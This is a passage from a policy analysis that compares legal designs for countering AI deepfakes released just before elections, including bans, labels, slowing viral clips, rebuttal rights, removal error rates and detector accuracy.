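| Does it help? | Somewhat. It stops campaigns that obey, but not anonymous attackers or genuine clips with false captions | Somewhat. It gives courts and platforms a clear reason to remove a fake, but won't deter every maker |
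| Is there a milder way? | Yes, a ban on realistic fakes that mislead people | Official warnings, which may not reach everyone before they vote |
| Cost to lawful speech | High. It covers satire, dubbing, AI voices for people who cannot speak, and rebuttals that replay the fake | Low, if satire and people who share a fake by mistake are outside it |

The best defence of the three-day ban is that people can still convey any message in another form. A candidate can record the same speech without AI, answer any accusation and campaign until the polls close, so the ban doesn't have the flaw that Black found in Alabama's law. It treats all parties alike and, like the Brazilian and South Korean bans, doesn't require officials to decide what is true. It is also shorter than the opinion-poll bans that the Hungarian and Slovenian courts rejected.

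In the United States, a ban on all synthetic media might avoid strict scrutiny because it wouldn't depend on the topic or message. But it would cover film trailers and children's cartoons, and courts strike down even neutral rules that restrict far more speech than necessary. Limiting the ban to content about candidates would reduce this problem but make the ban depend on the topic, as the California and Hawaii laws did.

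The ban would probably fail in Canada too, where the court rejected a three-day ban on polls because it covered good polls as well as bad ones. A European court might accept a version with exceptions for satire, labelled content and corrections. But those exceptions would make it close to an ordinary ban on deception, and officials would again have to judge what misleads people.

The ban on fake withdrawals is much easier to defend. Whether a candidate has withdrawn is a matter of fact and easy to check, as it was in Buenos Aires and Ireland. The lie harms voters whatever their politics, because it may lead them to give up a vote they wanted to cast. It closely resembles the false statements about voting procedures that Mendez thought a narrower law could cover, and it also resembles impersonation, which American law already punishes in some forms.

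The Eighth Circuit's reasoning is still a serious obstacle. Its judges would probably ask whether anyone had acted on the lie, which is very hard to prove when ballots are secret. They might also object that the law bans faking a candidate's withdrawal but not a candidate's death or disqualification. A legislature could answer that objection by covering all three. If the judges said counter-speech was enough, the state's best reply would be that a warning issued on polling day cannot help people who have already voted.

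The word "knowingly" is important in this rule. Just before Ukraine's presidential election in October 1999, the lawyer Sergey Salov distributed a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that the incumbent, Leonid Kuchma, had died. A court gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his freedom of expression. He had not made the forgery, and the Ukrainian courts had not shown that he was trying to deceive voters. Someone who shares a fake video of a candidate withdrawing to ask whether it is true needs the same protection.

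Even a well-drafted ban on fake withdrawals would not cover the Šimečka recording, which falsely showed a candidate plotting to rig a vote. For such fakes, Mendez suggested a law closer to defamation, under which only a candidate harmed by the falsehood could sue. Such a law would be easier to defend in court, but the candidate would usually have to prove harm after the election.

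## Comparing designs for a rule on AI content near a vote

To counter fakes released just before a vote, a legislature can ban all AI-made content for a few days, ban only deceptive content, require labels, restrict advertising, slow the spread of viral clips or protect the target's right to reply. Lawmakers, election authorities and researchers have proposed versions of each. No single design would have covered every late attack of recent years, but a ban on deceptive impersonation would have covered at least as many as a short ban on all synthetic media.

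### What each design would do

Brazil has the best-known short ban on synthetic media about candidates. Officials enforcing it don't have to decide what is true, but it also blocks a lot of harmless material. In Germany's 2025 election, the far-right party AfD used AI more than any other party, and Democracy Reporting International, a research group, found AI-generated content in about 7% of the party's posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under a ban like Brazil's, any of those posts that showed a politician would have been illegal in the last three days before the vote, even if labelled.

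Deceptive fakes seem to be much rarer. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, cites a count of 215 cases in 2024 across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections, or about four per country. The true number was higher, since some fakes go undetected. South Korea's election commission counted almost 400 deepfakes in its own election that year, under a law that also covers harmless ones, so these totals depend heavily on what a rule forbids.

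The Venice Commission's *Interpretative Declaration of the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2024) supports a narrower ban. The Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, wants states to prohibit and punish political deepfakes, meaning deceptive AI-generated content distributed to influence an election. The word "deceptive" excludes obvious cartoons and honest translations. Singapore's law is similar but also covers fakes made with ordinary editing software. The drawback is that somebody has only a few hours before the vote to establish that a recording is false.

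Powers Gardner and Cleland would leave AI out of the definition. They argue that a liar can switch to another tool if a law defines AI narrowly, and that a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing or even autocomplete. They would instead ban lies about when, where and how to vote, impersonation of candidates or election officials, invented endorsements, and hiding who paid for a message. A prosecutor would have to prove that the speaker knew the claim was false and meant to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The ban would apply only just before voting, when there is least time to reply, and would exempt parody, satire and news reporting.

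It makes sense to punish people for deceptive videos whether or not they used AI, since a video of an actor made up to look like Mauricio Macri could have misled Silvia Lospennato's supporters as easily as the AI version did. But punishment comes months after the vote, and voters need the correction before it. Prosecutions under laws that don't mention technology can also fail, as the acquittal over the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire showed.

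The narrowest ban would cover only false claims about the voting process or a candidate's withdrawal, however they were made. The judge who struck down California's deepfake laws suggested something similar for lies about how to vote. An election authority can check such claims against its own records and inform voters directly. *Elections in the Age of Information Laws* (Leaver, 2026), written for IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities, describes a WhatsApp chatbot that Argentina's electoral chamber launched before the 2023 elections to answer questions about voting. A similar service could tell people which candidates are still standing, in the same app where they may have received a fake withdrawal announcement. The ban's main weakness is that it leaves out most other lies, including a fabricated confession.

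Labels alone restrict speech less than any of these bans. India requires them, most American state laws accept them, and Powers Gardner and Cleland prefer disclosure to a ban wherever disclosure would be enough. Boselli and colleagues explain that Brazil requires an audio clip to carry its warning at the start, so anyone who cuts the first few seconds removes the warning. Someone trying to deceive voters won't add a warning at all, and officials still have to show that AI made the clip before they can act against the missing label.

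Meta's final-week rule is a pause on paid reach. The Venice Commission thinks that banning some paid political advertising on social media "may be an option" during elections, particularly where campaigns use AI to target small groups of voters. Campaigns can get round a pause by paying people instead of platforms. To prevent this, Brazil's 2026 rules treat prizes for people who post political clips as illegal paid propaganda, after campaigns ran such contests at the previous election. A pause also doesn't cover unpaid posts, which is how the best-known late fakes spread.

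A better response to a late attack is to slow the spread of unverified clips for a few hours, much as TikTok already does with election claims. The Venice Commission also suggests monitoring how material spreads, to avoid regulating content in ways that endanger free expression. Even private messages can be slowed. WhatsApp limits how many chats a user can forward a much-forwarded message to at once, without reading the message. A delay would hold back a genuine recording released at 8 pm on the last evening for as long as a fake, so it should end automatically if nobody has found a problem.

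A legislature could also keep its election silence but expressly permit rebuttal. According to a 2020 document quoted in the Carter Center's database of election standards, a ban on campaigning the day before a vote conflicts with the nature of the internet, where the whole campaign stays available. An exception for replies would not solve that problem, but it would remove the worst effect of silence during a late attack. The law could let anyone say, in any medium, that a claim about a candidate is false and show the evidence, while still forbidding them to ask for votes. Under such a law, Slovak television could have told viewers that the Šimečka recording was fake. Campaigns might abuse the exception, for example by having a friend publish a weak accusation so that the candidate can answer it on the evening news. Limiting replies to the facts of the accusation would make this less rewarding.

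### The designs applied to known attacks

In the table, the ban lasts 72 hours and uses Brazil's wording, the pause on adverts lasts one week, and the rules on deception and labels apply throughout the campaign. The New Hampshire calls went out two days before the primary, and the Texas video appeared 14 days before the midterms.

| Design | Slovakia, 2023: fake recording | France, 2017: leaked emails | Buenos Aires and Ireland, 2025: fake withdrawals | New Hampshire, 2024: cloned-voice calls | Texas, 2026: false accusation |
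|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ban on all synthetic media | Forbids the clip | Doesn't cover stolen emails | Forbids any video posted inside the window | Forbids the calls but cannot recall them | Starts 11 days too late |
| Ban on deceptive impersonation | Forbids the clip once somebody shows it is fake | Covers forged emails at most | Forbids the videos | Forbids the calls if it protects people who aren't candidates | Applies only if the video imitates a real person |
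| Ban on lies about voting or withdrawal | Doesn't cover a fake confession | Doesn't apply | Forbids the videos | Probably applies, as the calls told people to save their vote for November | Doesn't apply |
| Labels alone | Requires a label that the maker would have left out | Finds nothing to label | Requires a label that the makers would have left out | Requires a warning that the caller would have left out | Requires a label if AI made the video |
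| Pause on paid reach | Leaves unpaid posts alone | Leaves unpaid posts alone | Leaves unpaid posts alone and blocks paid denials | Doesn't cover phone calls | Starts a week too late |
| Slowing unverified clips | Slows the clip on Facebook but not in chain emails | Delays genuine and forged emails alike | Gives the denials time to spread | Doesn't cover phone calls | Gives checkers a few more hours |
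| Silence that permits rebuttal | Lets television report the denial | Lets Macron's team keep answering after midnight | Lets Lospennato say that she is still standing | Changes nothing, as replies were already lawful | Changes nothing, as replies were already lawful |

Even when a ban covers an attack, it helps voters only if a platform or official acts in time. Slowing a clip's spread and permitting a rebuttal don't require anyone to prove first that the clip is fake. A legislature can also combine these measures with a narrow ban.

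### How long the window should be

International guidance on election silence favours short periods. Under one standard in the Carter Center's database, campaigning normally stops one or two days before polling. Early voting weakens the case for such a short window. The next table shows how much voting would have taken place before the start of a 72-hour window that ends when the polls close.

| Vote | Voting opened | 72-hour window would have opened | Voting that came before it |
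|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 3 May 2025 | 22 April | 30 April | Early voting from 22 to 30 April |
| South Korea, 3 June 2026 | 29 May | 31 May | All early voting |
| Texas, 3 November 2026 | 19 October | 31 October | All early voting in person |
| New Zealand, 7 November 2026 | 26 October | 4 November | About ten of the twelve days of advance voting |

If half of all voters have cast their ballots before the window opens, a ban can protect only the other half, even if everyone obeys it. Early voters can still be misled by a fake released the evening before they vote, when a short window has not yet opened. Postal voters are even harder to protect with a window because they fill in their ballots on different days.

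Minnesota's window usually lasts 46 days, which avoids this problem. But that would be a very long time to ban all synthetic media about candidates, so the length of a window should depend on how much honest speech the rule stops. A ban on faking a candidate's withdrawal stops so little honest speech that it can apply all year. Powers Gardner and Cleland's narrower offences could also apply for weeks, and limiting them to the last few days before polling day would fail to protect many early voters.

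Another option is to let early voters change their votes. In Sweden, someone who has voted early can vote again at their polling station on election day, and the later vote replaces the earlier one. This makes a correction useful even to people who have already voted. It wouldn't help against a fake released on election day, and it requires a system that can find and cancel the earlier ballot.

### Scope and exemptions

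A rule that protects only candidates would not have covered the fakes of Macri and Biden. Adding election officials, as Powers Gardner and Cleland suggest, would cover a fake of an official announcing that a polling station has closed. It is probably better to base protection on the deception than on a list of people. If a realistic fake of a newsreader gives voters false information about a candidate, it makes little difference whether the newsreader is a public figure.

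Powers Gardner and Cleland focus on campaigns and paid consultants, which leaves out anonymous attackers. A legislature can solve this by letting courts order a fake labeled or removed no matter who posted it, while punishing only people who knowingly deceive voters.

A broader ban needs more exemptions. A ban on deceptive impersonation doesn't cover obvious satire, honest dubbing or a synthetic voice that a candidate with a speech impairment uses openly. A ban on all synthetic media needs a separate exemption for each of these, as well as for routine editing such as removing background noise. Each exemption gives officials more to judge and reduces the simplicity that was the ban's main attraction.

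Corrections and news reports that replay part of a fake need an exemption under either design. The law could require them to label the extract clearly as false throughout. An attacker might exploit the exemption by adding a faint "false" label to a fake and hoping viewers miss it, so the test should be whether an ordinary viewer would understand the correction.

### Who decides, and what they can order

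The Venice Commission recommends that an independent body enforce the rules, with enough resources to act quickly and an effective system of appeal. It also says that automated processing alone should not restrict lawful content. A detector could therefore flag clips for people to check, but it should not remove them by itself.

Independent decision-makers matter more than usual near a vote because a late decision can affect the result. Leaver warns that special powers to remove content during elections can become political if the safeguards are weak or the mandate is unclear. Brazil has independent courts and an active civil society, but a UN expert on free expression found that judges there had ordered many posts removed around the 2022 election without waiting for a complaint, sometimes through confidential decisions. People can't effectively appeal the removal of their posts if the reasons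 are secret. CIVICUS sees a similar tension in Singapore, where tight rules protected the electoral process but risked restricting free expression.

International IDEA, which advises governments on elections, recommends developing rules on AI locally, with many groups taking part, both during and between elections. The period between elections is the better time to settle the details, because parties are more likely to agree on a fair procedure when nobody knows whose candidate will need it first. International IDEA (2025) also wants platforms to allow independent audits of their data, which could show how quickly the platforms acted and how often they were wrong.

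The remedy should depend on how sure the decision-maker is. A platform can slow the spread of a suspicious clip at once, because that is easy to reverse. After a few hours it can attach the candidate's denial. Removal makes sense once an independent body has good evidence that the clip is false, and fines or prosecutions can wait until after the vote. Sexual deepfakes need faster removal, because they harm the person shown whether or not voters believe them. Brazil's 2026 rules forbid AI providers from letting their tools make such images of candidates.

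### How many removals would be mistakes

In a hypothetical example, software and users flag 10,000 posts in the last days of a campaign, and 5% of them break the rule. Reviewers decide correctly 90% of the time for both lawful and unlawful posts.

Of 10,000 flagged posts, 500 are unlawful. The reviewers remove 450 of these, along with 950 (10%) of the 9,500 lawful posts. Only 32% of the 1,400 posts they remove broke the rule. With the same reviewers, that percentage depends on the share of flagged posts that are unlawful.

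| Share of flagged posts that break the rule | Unlawful posts removed | Lawful posts removed | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

A share of 5% is plausible. In Britain's 2026 pilot, the election regulator acted on ten of the 147 flagged posts, or about 7%.

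A second review would make removals much more accurate. If another reviewer, also right 90% of the time, checks the 1,400 posts before removal, 405 unlawful and 95 lawful posts come down, so 81% of removals are correct. This assumes the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. In practice, a recording that misleads one reviewer will often mislead another, so the improvement would be smaller.

The 90% figure is high for a new clip with no other evidence about it. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 video detectors on 10,000 clips after applying the kind of compression that reposting causes. With the detectors set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested three audio detectors on speeches from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and synthetic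 versions of them. The best detector wrongly flagged 42% of the genuine recordings. People did not do much better in an online game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), where 1,768 players judged whether short recordings were real and called 36% of the genuine ones fake.

The next table applies these measured rates to the illustration, with 5% of the flagged posts fake.

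| Checker | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | Share of "fake" verdicts that are correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the illustration | 90% | 10% | 32% | Hypothetical |
| D3, a video detector | 74% | 44% | 8% | Liu and colleagues |
| WaveRep, a video detector | 12% | 0.5% | 56% | Liu and colleagues |
| DF-Arena-1B, an audio detector | 75% | 42% | 9% | Gris and colleagues |
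| Human listeners | 71% | 36% | 9% | Müller and Choong |

WaveRep is right more often than the others when it flags something as fake, but it misses 88% of the fakes. Its makers or users could change the threshold to catch more, but this would also produce more false alarms.

These tests are deliberately hard, and some tools do much better on other material. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their listeners was right 94.5% of the time. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested tools on political images and videos that people had shared online. The best commercial tool judged 93.5% of the images correctly. But most of the videos were fake, and all three commercial video tools were less accurate than a rule that called every video fake. The companies may have improved their tools since those tests in September 2025.

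Detection also tends to get harder as a clip spreads. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to a video as people share it. The percentage of fakes that models trained for the task could recognise fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Officials should therefore try to get the earliest copy of a suspicious clip.

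Small edits are another difficulty. Gris and colleagues also changed single words or phrases in genuine speeches, such as turning "approved" into "rejected", and found these partial fakes harder to detect than fully synthetic speech. DF-Arena-1B examines only the first four seconds of a recording, so it can't detect a word changed after that point.

AI detectors are most useful under a ban on all synthetic media, where showing that AI made a clip of a candidate is nearly enough to prove a violation. Officials enforcing a ban on deception must also decide whether the clip misleads anyone, and those enforcing a ban on false claims that a candidate has withdrawn may not need a detector at all.

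### When the recording is real

Politicians can benefit from dismissing true evidence as fake, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend". In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults accounts of real political scandals, followed by hypothetical responses from the politician. When the scandal was reported in writing, politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic largely failed against video.

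That last result is reassuring, but it predates today's most realistic video generators, and people may now find it easier to believe that a video is fake. There is some evidence of this for audio. In 2021, people who played an earlier version of Müller and Choong's game recognised 72.7% of genuine recordings as real. In 2026 the figure was 64.1%, while players' accuracy on fakes barely changed. The fall suggests that false denials are becoming easier to believe, although it may not reflect how people listen to the news, because the players volunteered for a game about spotting fakes and the two studies used different recordings.

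Without any special rule, a candidate caught in a genuine recording can only claim it is fake and hope people believe them. A fast removal procedure gives the candidate a way to get the recording taken down before the vote. A removal order also makes the claim more convincing, because people will assume that a court or election authority has found the recording to be fake. Even if a judge restores the recording the day after the vote, it will be too late to affect how people voted.

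A ban on all synthetic media makes this tactic easier because the candidate can point to minor AI editing without disputing the words. Under a ban on deception, the candidate must at least claim that the words are false, which journalists can investigate.

Reversing the burden of proof, as Brazilian judges can, increases the risk further. The person who posted the recording could ask for a technical test, but the best detector in the Brazilian study labelled genuine recordings as fake about two times in five. The other two did so at least nine times in ten, so a campaign that could choose its own detector could easily find one that supported its denial. Brazil's rules let some users ask a court to restore a removed post, but the user again has to show that the post was lawful.

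Several safeguards would discourage false denials. A court could require the candidate to sign a declaration that the recording is false, with a penalty for lying, as Singapore does. It could refuse to treat a single detector's result as proof and ask for other evidence, such as where the candidate was at the time, the original file or the full conversation. It could also reverse the burden of proof only for campaigns that made the content, since they can keep records of how they made it.

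A penalty after the vote may not deter a candidate from claiming that a genuine recording is fake if the candidate expects to lose unless it is taken down. When the evidence is unclear, it is therefore safer to leave the recording online with the candidate's denial attached. Some voters will believe a fake recording despite the denial, but removing a genuine one leaves voters with only the candidate's word.
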